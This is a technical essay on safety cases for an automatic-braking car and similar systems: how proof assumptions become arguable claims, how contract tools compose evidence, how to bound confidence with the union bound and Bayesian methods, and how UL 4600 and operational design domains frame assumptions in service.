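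Version 3 of GSN has a similar notation, which the working group's summary of changes links to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. A dashed arrow from a goal or solution challenges any element or link in the diagram, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. Oddly, authors can now attach evidence against an assumption but still not evidence for it. For example, they can use the wet-road test to challenge the assumption "6 m/s² or more", but can add the successful dry-road tests only as a challenge to that challenge. An author with both sets of results would do better to turn the assumption into a goal.

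The working group leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads through the rest of the argument. A goal with several independent lines of support may survive the loss of one. The braking theorem leaves less room for judgement, because without the deceleration bound it gives G1 no support.

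## How does a formal assumption become a claim that can be argued?

An author who turns the deceleration bound into a goal has to find support for it, and a line from a proof is hard to support. The line *a* ≥ 6 mentions no road, tyre or weather, so nobody can tell which tests would bear on it. Turning it into a claim that people can argue about takes five steps:

1. List every hypothesis of the theorem, including those about the compiler, the hardware and the tools.
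2. Say what each symbol refers to in the world.
3. State the environment claim in plain words.
4. Choose how to discharge it.
5. Name who answers for it.

### The deceleration bound in five steps

The braking theorem has nine hypotheses. Three are bounds, including the one on deceleration. Three more are that the obstacle is stationary, the speed is 15 m/s, and the sensor detects the obstacle in time. The last three concern the program. If the engineers proved the theorem about source code, the compiler must have translated that code correctly, the processor must execute the result correctly, and the proof checker must not have accepted a faulty proof.

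The symbol *a* stands for the lowest rate at which the car loses speed between full braking and standstill.

In plain words, the claim becomes: "On every road where people use automatic braking, in any weather, and with any tyres and load that the manufacturer allows, the car loses speed at 6 m/s² or more from full braking until it stops." Anybody can now see that the claim is false, because some of those roads have ice on them. The engineers have to narrow the claim or change the car, and they have several ways to do so:

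| Way to discharge | For the deceleration bound | What somebody still has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another component's guarantee | The brake supplier guarantees a minimum braking force | The tyres can transmit that force to the road |
| Test | Drivers brake as hard as possible on wet and dry roads | Untested roads, tyres and loads are no worse |
| Supplier's statement | The tyre maker states a minimum grip on wet asphalt | The figure covers worn tyres and the roads in question |
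| Restriction on use | The car drives itself only on dry roads | Something keeps it off wet ones |
| Runtime monitor | A program detects a wet road and slows the car to 12.4 m/s | It does so in time, and the road still allows 4 m/s² |
| Accepted risk | A named manager accepts collisions on black ice | Such ice is rare enough |

(At 4 m/s², a car that brakes from 12.4 m/s at the usual trigger distance still stops 2 m short.)

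A real safety case would probably combine several rows, such as tests for wet asphalt, a restriction for snow and an accepted risk for black ice. Accepting a risk doesn't strictly discharge an assumption, because it records an exception to the claim rather than giving grounds for it. Each entry in the last column is another claim that the engineers have to treat in the same way, until they reach evidence or a doubt that somebody accepts.

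Whether the other steps happen often depends on the last one, making someone responsible for the assumption. A brake engineer can take responsibility for the braking force and a tyre maker for the grip, but only the company that decides where the car drives can take responsibility for the roads. Nobody was responsible in this way for the assumptions about Ariane 5's trajectory.

### Getting the list out of the tools

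Proof tools rely on many conditions that they don't print, and it takes an expert to name them. Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, in *Explicit Assumptions*, describe how the company Altran UK dealt with this in a large application written mostly in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. One of its programs had 61,000 lines of SPARK and 26,000 lines of C, which the SPARK tools could not analyse. Whenever SPARK code called a C function, the proof assumed that the function behaved properly. Altran's engineers wrote out what "properly" meant and matched each condition to a check:

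- The two languages use the same data types. (A program generates both sets of definitions from one description.)
- The C function gives every variable a value before use. (An automatic checker enforces coding rules.)
- It touches only the data that its contract mentions. (A reviewer reads the code.)
- It causes no run-time errors. (Engineers test it.)

This worked reliably, but maintaining the argument over the life of the project took a lot of time, money and paperwork. Kanig and colleagues therefore want every verification tool to output its assumptions along with its results, in the form

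*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ → *C*

where *C* is what the tool has shown and the *A*s are what it relied on. Results from testing can take the same form. Software can then chain the implications together and answer two questions that matter for a safety case: which unverified assumptions a claim rests on, and which claims lose their support if an assumption turns out to be false.

SPARK also lets programmers add their own assumptions. In one example, a counter would eventually exceed the largest number it can hold, and the programmer tells the prover to assume that it never does, giving the reason "system is rebooted every day". If the counter is a 32-bit integer and goes up a thousand times a second, it overflows after about 25 days. The reason is already an environment claim in plain words. Such a claim needs an owner because the programmer cannot make anyone reboot the system.

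Such a list contains only the kinds of assumption the toolmakers thought of. Kanig and colleagues leave the correctness of the compiler, the hardware and the verification tool out of their scheme, and do not settle how much testing is enough to replace a proof. In *Contracts in System Development*, Hugues and Procter (2023) treat the conditions under which an analysis gives correct results as a contract between the tool and the model it analyses, and note that these conditions often remain implicit.

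Language models can now do much of the listing of assumptions. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Accord, a system in which language models write contracts and proofs for C libraries and the proof checker Rocq checks them. Accord established memory safety, the absence of invalid memory accesses, for 259 functions, many from an industrial cryptographic library.

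Some preconditions come to light when a proof fails. One small function counts the entries in a list. Its proof fails where the function adds 1 to the count, because the total might exceed the largest integer that C can store there. The contract therefore needs a precondition that the list is short enough. Other functions in the library have to help discharge this precondition. The contract for adding an entry originally guaranteed only that *some* list would exist afterwards, so a caller could not infer its length. The revised contract guarantees that the result is the old list with the new entry in front.

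A library has no main program that fixes the order of calls, so Accord also produces a protocol of permitted calls. A program that follows the protocol causes no run-time errors of the kinds the proof covers. To rule out a vacuous protocol, Accord proves that at least one permitted sequence uses every function.

A proof checker accepts a precondition whether it is a fair demand on the environment or a way around a defect. People review the contracts twice, in plain language before the models formalise them and again at the end. For each precondition, they ask why the caller should have to satisfy it and which uses it excludes. The review took between ten minutes and eight hours per library or program. In one case, a contract required callers to choose an algorithm before storing random bytes. The proof of the storing function did not need that condition, so a reviewer checked what happened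 when a caller stored the bytes first. The library accepted an empty buffer, then set the expected length to 16 bytes, and later tried to copy 16 bytes from the empty buffer. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

The proofs still depend on the Rocq checker, on a mathematical model of C, and on the translation into that model. They also assume that the compiler does not use one common optimisation, which assumes that pointers to different types never refer to the same memory. "We compile the library with this optimisation off" is close to an ideal environment claim because a build engineer can check it in a minute. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may still miss an omission or an unjustified restriction.

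### Generating the argument from the design

If one component's guarantee discharges another's assumption, software can generate that part of the safety case. AGREE and Resolute, two tools from the aerospace company Rockwell Collins and its collaborators, work on the same model of a system's architecture. AGREE checks whether the components' contracts together imply the system's contract, and Resolute builds an argument from the model. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes a workflow in which engineers verify the design with AGREE and then document the evidence with Resolute.

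*Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) demonstrates the second tool on a drone. The main claim is that the motor controller receives commands only from the ground station, which requires every command to pass through a decryption component. The engineer writes a rule that a component meets this requirement if each incoming connection carries either sensor data or decrypted messages. Resolute follows the connections through the model and produces one subclaim for each. Under the same rules, the argument failed when the model included a safety controller that could send messages directly to the drone. Resolute can also rerun an outside analysis each time it builds the argument, so that the safety case doesn't cite results for an old design.

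The argument is only as good as its rules. One rule treats a program's memory as protected if the model lists its operating system as seL4. That label doesn't show that the drone runs seL4, or that its hardware meets the assumptions of the seL4 proof. Similarly, an engineer could write a rule that accepts the deceleration claim whenever the model refers to a brake test report, whatever the report contains. Gacek and colleagues say that Resolute cannot judge the rules and that experts have to. The 2014 version also had no dedicated way to state assumptions.

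In *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues generate arguments that make the assumptions prominent. For each contract, their software creates a goal that the contract is satisfied with sufficient confidence. Under it are separate goals that the environment meets the contract's assumptions, that the contract is sufficiently complete, and, if the component has parts, that the parts' contracts together establish the component's contract. Each assumption leads to a claim that needs support, where an author drawing the argument by hand might have used an assumption oval. Checking contracts against one another can support the goals about the environment and the parts, at least for the model, but it can't support the completeness goal, because a condition that no contract mentions won't fail any check.

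### When the specifications are in English

Most industrial specifications are in ordinary language, which neither AGREE nor a theorem prover can read. In *Formally Proving Compositionality in Industrial Systems with Informal Specifications*, Nyberg, Westman and Gurov therefore treat each specification as a symbol with unknown contents. Engineers read the documents and record which specifications imply which others. A theorem prover then checks whether these judgements are enough to prove compositionality.

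Their main example has two components, and it fits the sensor and the controller of the car. Let *A* be the assumption of the whole system (clear air and the two brake figures) and *G* its guarantee (the car stops 2 m short). The sensor has the contract (*A*₁, *G*₁) and the controller (*A*₂, *G*₂). The engineers have to make four judgements:

- *A* implies the sensor's assumption *A*₁.
- *A* and the sensor's guarantee *G*₁ together imply the controller's assumption *A*₂.
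- The controller's guarantee *G*₂ implies *G*.
- *A* stays true when engineers connect further components.

From these, the prover HOL4 automatically derived that any two components that meet their contracts also meet the system's contract when connected. Some specifications fail the fourth judgement, even though it looks trivial for clear air. For example, "Nothing writes to signal *x*" may be true of one component but become false when a second component joins it.

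The prover would detect a missing engineering judgement but not a wrong one. Suppose the system's specification assumes "good visibility", the sensor's assumes "clear air", and an engineer records that the first implies the second. If "good visibility" means that a driver can see 100 m ahead, light mist could meet the system's assumption and violate the sensor's, and the prover would still accept the derivation. Nyberg and colleagues presume that each specification has one unambiguous meaning, which people have to provide in the second of the five steps, before the prover can help.

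### Assumptions of use

A supplier often develops a component without knowing which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a component a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down its guesses about what the vehicle will require of the component and what conditions the vehicle will provide. Engineers commonly call the conditions *assumptions of use*. The carmaker has to confirm them for its own vehicle before relying on the supplier's safety evidence. If a supplier sold the braking program to several carmakers, "the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more" would be one of its assumptions of use.

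A single list of assumptions is awkward because vehicles differ, so Sljivo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contract. A component can be used only in environments that meet the assumptions of its *strong* contracts. The assumptions of a *weak* contract need to hold only where someone wants its guarantee. The braking program could have one weak contract for roads that allow 6 m/s² of braking at 15 m/s and another for roads that allow 4 m/s² at 12.4 m/s.

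They tried this on a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a lifting arm. A reusable component moves the arm to a preset position, and it must not issue a faulty command. All versions need correct input from the operator. Beyond that, the requirements depend on the vehicle:

| | Fixed arm position | Adjustable arm position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle can drive fast | correct ground-speed sensor | correct ground-speed sensor and position setting |
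| Vehicle cannot drive fast | nothing further | correct position setting |

The loader in the study could reach 70 km/h, was not allowed to move its arm while driving above 20 km/h, and had a fixed arm position. The software selected the contract in the top left cell and generated the argument from it. Without this selection, the safety case would have contained claims about a position setting that this loader doesn't have. However, the software can only select contracts for vehicles that the supplier foresaw.

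### Why a complete list is out of reach

Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, object to any method that treats the written assumptions as if they were all the assumptions. Their example is a fuel gauge for heavy road vehicles. One of its software components, the sensor reader, converts a sample *f* from the fuel sensor into a percentage:

100 × (*f* − *f*min) / (*f*max − *f*min), rounded down and limited to the range from 0 to 100

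Here *f*min and *f*max are the samples for an empty and a full tank. Software has no mass or energy with which to cause harm directly, so the danger becomes apparent only when somebody looks beyond this contract to the whole vehicle. A driver who trusts a wrong gauge may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control without engine power.

The formula turns every sample above *f*max into 100%. If a broken sensor sends a very high signal, the sensor reader meets its contract by reporting a full tank. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the rest of the system uses the reading, which the component's developers may not know. Graydon and Bate call the safety contracts of a reusable component "guesses about what might be required".

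The assumptions are also hard to get right, because nobody can prove that a formal model does not oversimplify the world, and developers cannot reliably name everything their software relies on. So even after engineers confirm every assumption on the list, they still don't know that the component is safe in their system.

If a theorem is valid and its hypotheses are true, its guarantee must also be true, so logically no unlisted assumption can matter. But this leaves two gaps, one of which is between the model and the machine. The braking proof has this gap because it treats the distance reading as continuous, while a real sensor might deliver ten readings a second. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m between readings, so the program may brake up to 1.5 m late and stop only 0.5 m from the obstacle, even with all three bounds satisfied.

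The other gap is between meeting the guarantee and being safe. A car that stops exactly as guaranteed may still be hit from behind by a lorry. The theorem needs no assumption about following traffic, so even a complete list of its assumptions would not include one.

### Testing the remedy

Graydon and Bate's answer is that engineers should carry out a new safety analysis for every system in which they use the component. They identify the hazards of the whole system, work out how the component could contribute to them, and derive what it must do. They may reuse the component's existing safety argument if three conditions hold:

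- The requirements that its developers assumed cover the ones that the new analysis produced.
- The system satisfies the documented assumptions.
- The analysts find nothing else in the new setting that undermines the evidence.

If not, they need new evidence. They need some new evidence either way, because recompiling a program for another processor means running its tests again. One of Graydon and Bate's sample contracts guarantees that a task finishes within 1 millisecond, assuming a named compiler without optimisation and a named processor at 200 MHz, with its caches off and no interruptions. Few other systems will match those conditions, so Graydon and Bate label the figure "informative only". It helps an engineer choose a component, but a safety case should not rely on it.

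The remedy works well for the car. An analyst who starts from "the car hits an obstacle" and asks how that could happen will probably think of slippery roads, even if no one listed the weather. Starting from "another vehicle hits the car" leads the analyst to the lorry. The gap between sensor readings is harder to spot, although Graydon and Bate's list of timing problems includes inputs that are too old.

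A new analysis can also miss things. In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues derived contracts for an aircraft's wheel brakes from a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. The brakes had to respond within 10 milliseconds. The team used the tree to set limits on four delays, including 4 milliseconds each for the hydraulics and the control unit. The tree did not include the processor or the compiler, which also affect the software's timing. The team added them because they knew such an analysis easily leaves them out.

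They also propose checking that every relevant branch of the tree has a matching assumption in the contract. This is useful after a design change. When they added a watchdog, which starts the emergency brake if no command arrives within 9 milliseconds, the old contract no longer covered the new tree. But the check only compares the tree with the contract, so it can't find a cause that is missing from both. The watchdog's own contract has no assumptions, but a watchdog can only measure 9 milliseconds with a clock that runs at the right speed, so this contract seems to lack an assumption too.

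The remedy therefore doesn't give a complete list of assumptions, and Graydon and Bate don't claim that it does. It helps because the component's developers look for what their proof needs, while the system's analysts look for what could cause an accident, so an assumption is left out only if both groups miss it. The advantage shrinks if the analysts start from the supplier's list and only check off its items. The second search also costs money that reuse was supposed to save. Sljivo (2018), in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, notes that a safety case can often cost more to develop than the system itself, so companies have a strong reason to cut this search short.

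The third condition for reuse is the easiest to abuse, because analysts who barely search will also find nothing. To support the claim that a contract is sufficiently complete, a safety case has to record who searched, which hazards they started from, and what they knew about the new system. A reviewer can then judge whether the analysts would have noticed a relevant condition, such as a wet road.

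## How strong is a conclusion that rests on proofs, tests and assumptions together?

Some doubt remains about each assumption analysts find, however carefully they search. A single argument may also combine different kinds of evidence, such as a proof, a test report and a supplier's promise. Analysts must then judge how strong the conclusion is overall, and elementary probability gives a minimum for that strength.

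### Adding up the doubts

Suppose that the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ together imply the guarantee *G*. If *G* is false, at least one assumption must be false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. Therefore

*P*(*G*) ≥ 1 − (*P*(not *A*₁) + … + *P*(not *A*ₙ))

For the braking car, take one emergency stop at random from all those the car will make, and suppose the engineers have these doubts:

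| Assumption | Probability that it fails |
| --- | --- |
| The measured distance is wrong by at most 1 m | 1% |
| The brakes reach full force within 0.2 s | 0.1% |
| The car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more | 2% |
| Sum | 3.1% |

The car then stops at least 2 m short with a probability of at least 96.9%. (The theorem's other six hypotheses would each add a term.)

The engineers should focus on reducing the 2% doubt. Halving it would raise the bound from 96.9% to 97.9%, while removing all doubt about the brake delay would raise it only to 97.0%. A better proof would not raise the bound, because the calculation already treats the theorem as certain. If someone had a 0.01% doubt about the proof checker, the bound would be 96.89%, and a second checker could add at most 0.01 percentage points.

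The true probability may be higher, because the car may stop in time even when an assumption fails, and because failures may coincide, as when heavy rain both disturbs the sensor and makes the road slippery. If the assumptions fail independently, all three hold in 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.98, or 96.92%, of stops. If the two less likely failures happen only when the road is also too slippery, all three hold in 98% of stops. The figure can't fall below 96.9%, however the failures depend on each other. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mistakenly lists independence among the conditions for this bound. Unlike multiplying the probabilities, adding the doubts doesn't require independence.

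The percentages being added must all refer to the same thing. A *probabilistic contract* is one that holds with at least a stated probability. It can use a supplier's promise that errors will be below 1 m in 99% of readings, because the remaining 1% can be included in the sum. But that 1% is a share of readings, not stops. If a stop depends on fifty accurate readings, the chance that at least one is inaccurate could be as high as 50%.

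The bound also weakens quickly as the argument grows. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies it to a fragment of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The fragment has seven uncertain parts, and 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in each. With fifty assumptions at 2% doubt each, the bound is zero, which gives no information about whether the system will fail.

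### Proofs, tests and supplier promises in one calculation

Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that does this bookkeeping for contracts. Earlier work on probabilistic contracts was mainly abstract theory, while ScenicProver also helps engineers obtain the probabilities. It extends Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes to a simulator, and accepts three kinds of evidence that a component meets its contract:

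- Tests: the tool simulates randomly chosen scenes and counts how many satisfy the contract.
- Proofs: the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, and the contract gets a probability of 100%.
- Assumptions: the user enters a probability, for instance because a supplier vouches for the component.

Each result consists of a probability and a confidence. In one series, 3,374 of 3,594 valid simulations (93.88%) satisfied the contract. The true probability may be lower, so ScenicProver reports a probability of at least 92.55%, with 99.9% confidence. This confidence means that the method would report too high a figure in at most one series in a thousand.

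When ScenicProver composes two contracts with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the result holds with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, by the union bound. It multiplies their confidences, because the combined figure is reliable if both original figures are correct. Pacti calculates many combined contracts, and the user can supply Lean proofs for steps it can't handle.

Vin and colleagues tried this on a simulated emergency-braking system that must keep a car more than 5 m behind the car in front:

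| Contract | Evidence | Probability at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception system estimates the distance to within 0.1 m | supplier guarantees and a proof in some conditions, simulation in the rest | 95.59% |
| Controller brakes fully when the estimated distance is too short | proof | 100% |
| Actuator slows the car by a fixed amount per time step under full braking | assumption | 99% |
| Speedometer is correct | assumption | 100% |

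The bound for the system is 95.59% + 99% − 100%, or 94.59%.

The perception system takes the median of a radar, a laser and a camera reading. The radar's supplier guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's supplier does so in weather without rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. This proof covered 35% of the input space. Vin and colleagues counted those scenes as passes without simulating them, and spent all their testing time on the other 65%. They compared the system bounds with and without this split, all at 99.8% confidence:

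| Testing time | Without the split | With the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 27.87% | 49.12% |
| 15 minutes | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 1 hour | 90.49% | 93.10% |
| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Fifteen minutes with the split gave a better bound than eight hours without it.

Vin and colleagues assumed the actuator contract at 99%, so no amount of testing of the perception system could raise the system bound above 99%. The practical limit is lower because, in the eight-hour run with the split, the perception system passed in 96.43% of scenes, including those that nobody simulated. If that rate continued, unlimited testing would bring the system bound to about 95.4%, and raising it further would require better sensors.

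The published counts also give reason to question the size of the gain. If the perception system never fails in the 35% that the proof covers, the two methods should find about the same failure rate over the whole input space. The rate was 3.6% with the split and 6.1% without it. Each run had thousands of scenes, so this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points gained. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes have broken the guarantee that the proof assumes. If so, the split raised the bound partly by skipping tests that the system would have failed.

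The 94.59% bound applies to the statement "if the system's assumptions hold, the car keeps its distance". Those assumptions include that neither car exceeds 5.4 m/s, that neither changes speed faster than set limits, and that the braking car starts from rest. A safety case would have to support these assumptions as environment claims and subtract the doubt about each from the bound. It would also have to support the suppliers' contracts, which Vin and colleagues treated as certain, and subtract the doubt about them. They state that their test results hold only for the simulated system, and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

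### When the evidence shares a cause

Vin and colleagues assume that all the evidence is independent, which is necessary for multiplying the confidences but not for adding the doubts. Suppose one simulator supplies the figures for both the perception system and the brakes, and it models rain badly. The two figures will tend to be wrong together, so their product isn't the probability that both are right.

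Applying the union bound again shows that, if the two figures have confidences *c*₁ and *c*₂, both are right with a confidence of at least *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 1, even if their errors depend on each other. For two results at 99.9%, this gives 99.8%, while multiplying gives 99.8001%, so assuming independence makes almost no difference. The difference is larger at low confidence, where two results at 80% give 64% by multiplication but only 60% in the worst case.

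The bad simulator is a bigger problem for the individual confidence levels. The 99.9% accounts for luck in the choice of scenes but not for the possibility that every scene is unrealistic. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator is misleading, the guaranteed confidence falls from 99.8% to 94.8%. More simulation can't recover those 5 points, but braking tests on real wet roads might.

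Dependence is most dangerous when an argument multiplies doubts, because this produces very high confidence from moderate evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, and the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the same misunderstanding of the program could cause both to fail, the combined confidence might be as low as 95%, in which case the analysis would have added nothing.

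### The dispute over numerical confidence

The doubts of 1%, 0.1% and 2% in the braking example are invented, and critics of numerical confidence ask where real ones would come from. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve published techniques and found counterexamples to nine. They kept close to the examples in the original papers to make it harder to accuse them of misusing a technique.

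One of these techniques scores an argument's sufficiency from 0 to 1. An argument that a system was safe from 21 hazards scored 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with strong evidence to the contrary, and the score fell only to 0.765. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anybody knew about it, the score dropped to 0.079. With another technique, when they reduced confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell from 90.0% to 86.4%.

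The union bound doesn't hide a bad premise in this way, because 90% doubt about one hazard limits the result to 10%, however good the other evidence is. But the bound depends on how the author divides up the argument. If the author splits a hazard with 1% doubt into ten smaller ones and assigns 1% doubt to each, the bound falls by 9 percentage points. The smaller hazards should get smaller doubts, but the formula doesn't ensure that they do.

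Graydon and Holloway's more general objections also apply to the union bound. They found no trustworthy source for the input figures, and they worried that numbers would give readers a false sense of precision. Few of the papers explained how to get from a confidence figure to a decision, so a reader can't tell whether 80% is enough. Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that results are similar across different analysts and across different acceptable arguments for the same system, and that systems with high calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Without that evidence, they saw no justification for using these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

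Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids the counterexamples because assessors check the argument's logic and investigate its defeaters before they calculate anything. Assessors would reject a hazard list with 0.1% confidence at that stage. This deals with the extreme cases, but assessors still have to decide how much confidence they need to accept a claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend adding doubts as a general method, because it gives very low figures for large arguments and ignores how the subclaims relate. They now choose a formula for each step. For three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%, some of the options are:

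| Formula | When to use it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the doubts | nothing known about dependence | 55% |
| Multiply the confidences | all subclaims needed, and independent | 61.2% |
| Average the confidences | each subclaim covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | 85% |
| Multiply the doubts | each subclaim supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

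The choice of formula for combining confidence in the subclaims affects the result far more here than a few points of confidence in any one of them, and an author who wants a high figure can easily choose a formula that gives one. A contract proof leaves less choice because it needs every assumption to hold. Engineers seldom know how the failures of these assumptions depend on each other, so they should add the probabilities that each one fails. Averaging the braking figures would give 99.0%, although all three assumptions can hold together in at most 98% of stops.

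The new method can also produce the odd result that extra evidence lowers confidence. If assessors are only 90% confident that testing and code analysis are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone.

They offer no experiment of the kind that Graydon and Holloway asked for, and they acknowledge that practitioners in several surveys showed little enthusiasm for numbers. They want to use numbers only to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth collecting. Whether a case is acceptable would still depend on logic and the search for defeaters. This seems right for the braking example. Even if the 2% were five times too high, it would still exceed the 0.1% for the brake delay, so the advice to work on the road before the brakes is fairly safe, though the 96.9% itself deserves much less trust.

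Numbers can also show what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that weights the risk in each case by its probability. Suppose assessors are 99% confident in an argument that one stop in a million fails, and believe that one in a thousand fails if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. If the assessors know nothing about that case, they have to allow for every stop failing, and the risk they can defend rises to about 1%.

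### Starting from less than a full set of beliefs

Operating experience can replace some of the guesswork. Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with test results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that a complete prior usually contains more than the assessor can justify. When tests produce few or no failures, these unjustified details can determine the result. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. Of the priors consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

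Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that at most one stop in 100,000 fails, and wants to claim that at most one in 1,000 does. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. A run of 1,000 stops without a failure has a probability of about 99% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher one. By Bayes' theorem, confidence in the claim after such a run is at least

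(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 96%

After 5,000 stops without a failure, the result is guaranteed to be at least 99.9%. The assessor still has to justify the initial 90% confidence, but not a whole probability distribution. If the assessor can't justify any initial confidence, the guaranteed result stays at zero however long the tests go on.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that no single prior is the most cautious for every question, and that using the wrong one makes the answer too optimistic. The calculation above treats the stops as independent, but a thousand stops on the same dry road are much weaker evidence than a thousand on different roads. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), assuming independence can make a claim extremely optimistic, though it doesn't always. An assessor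 can include doubt about independence in the calculation and see how much confidence remains.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records lacking detail can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. It studies software such as a monitor that decides whether to let an automated car carry out its plan. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason, but a log may record only that it failed. A more detailed log is hard to produce because, once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe whether the car would otherwise have hit something. Engineers have to reconstruct that from a simulation, so the evidence from the road again depends partly on a model.

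## How are assumptions about roads and traffic stated and checked in service?

The developers of a driverless car have to keep checking their assumptions long after they have written the safety case, because records from the road only accumulate once cars are in use. UL 4600, a safety standard for products that operate without human supervision, requires these checks. UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards body, first published the standard in 2020, and the current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless lorries.

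### What UL 4600 requires

To conform to UL 4600, a developer has to write a safety case for the *item*, meaning the vehicle and everything else its safety relies on, including infrastructure, services and support processes. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes the standard's core chapters as numbered clauses with "prompt elements" under them, which are topics for the safety case to address. Each prompt element has a grade, from mandatory down to recommended, and some describe pitfalls. UL doesn't consider the lists exhaustive and expects each team to add whatever matters for its own vehicle.

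UL 4600 leaves the developer to choose sensors and braking performance, whereas a prescriptive standard might set requirements for them that a laboratory could test a car against. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a log of hazards but accepted any reasonable way of finding them. According to UL, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. For the braking car, the standard would require an argument that the roads allow whatever figure the developers rely on, but it would not require that figure to be 6 m/s².

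This freedom makes the assessors important. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher and a principal contributor to UL 4600, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the standard requires an independent assessor. The assessor may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess the technical substance. A company can therefore conform without any outsider judging whether its assumptions are true, which is less than the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board asked for.

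### The operational design domain as an assumption

The *operational design domain* (ODD) of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions its makers designed it to operate in. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, and covers weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard, provides a vocabulary for writing ODDs and sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes a description of the ODD of every company with a permit, as the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) noted in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission.

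An ODD looks like the assumption *A* in a whole-vehicle contract that guarantees safe driving as long as conditions stay within the ODD. Some of the contract theory applies here. If a company extends its ODD from dry roads to light rain, the new contract assumes less, so the old argument is no longer enough. If the company narrows the ODD, the old argument still works, but something has to keep the cars out of the excluded conditions.

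The comparison becomes difficult when an engineer tries to connect the ODD to a proof. The system's assumption has to imply every assumption that no component discharges. Suppose the ODD is "paved city roads, dry or in light rain". The braking theorem requires a deceleration of 6 m/s², and therefore a friction coefficient of about 0.61. Meteorologists usually call rain light if less than 2.5 mm falls in an hour, but the rainfall rate doesn't determine friction. A road in light rain could allow almost 8 m/s², like the wet asphalt in Ahrens and colleagues' tests, or only about 3.9 m/s², like the wet asphalt in *OSC2Runner*. Excluding rain from the ODD wouldn't guarantee enough friction, because a road can stay wet for hours after the rain stops.

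The developers could instead write the number into the ODD and allow only roads with a friction coefficient of at least 0.61. The ODD would then imply the theorem's assumption, but a dispatcher could not tell from a map or a weather forecast where the cars may go. A dispatcher can check for "light rain", but that description implies nothing about braking. A safety case probably needs both descriptions, with an explicit claim that roads meeting the one a dispatcher can check always have the required friction. Braking tests are evidence for that claim.

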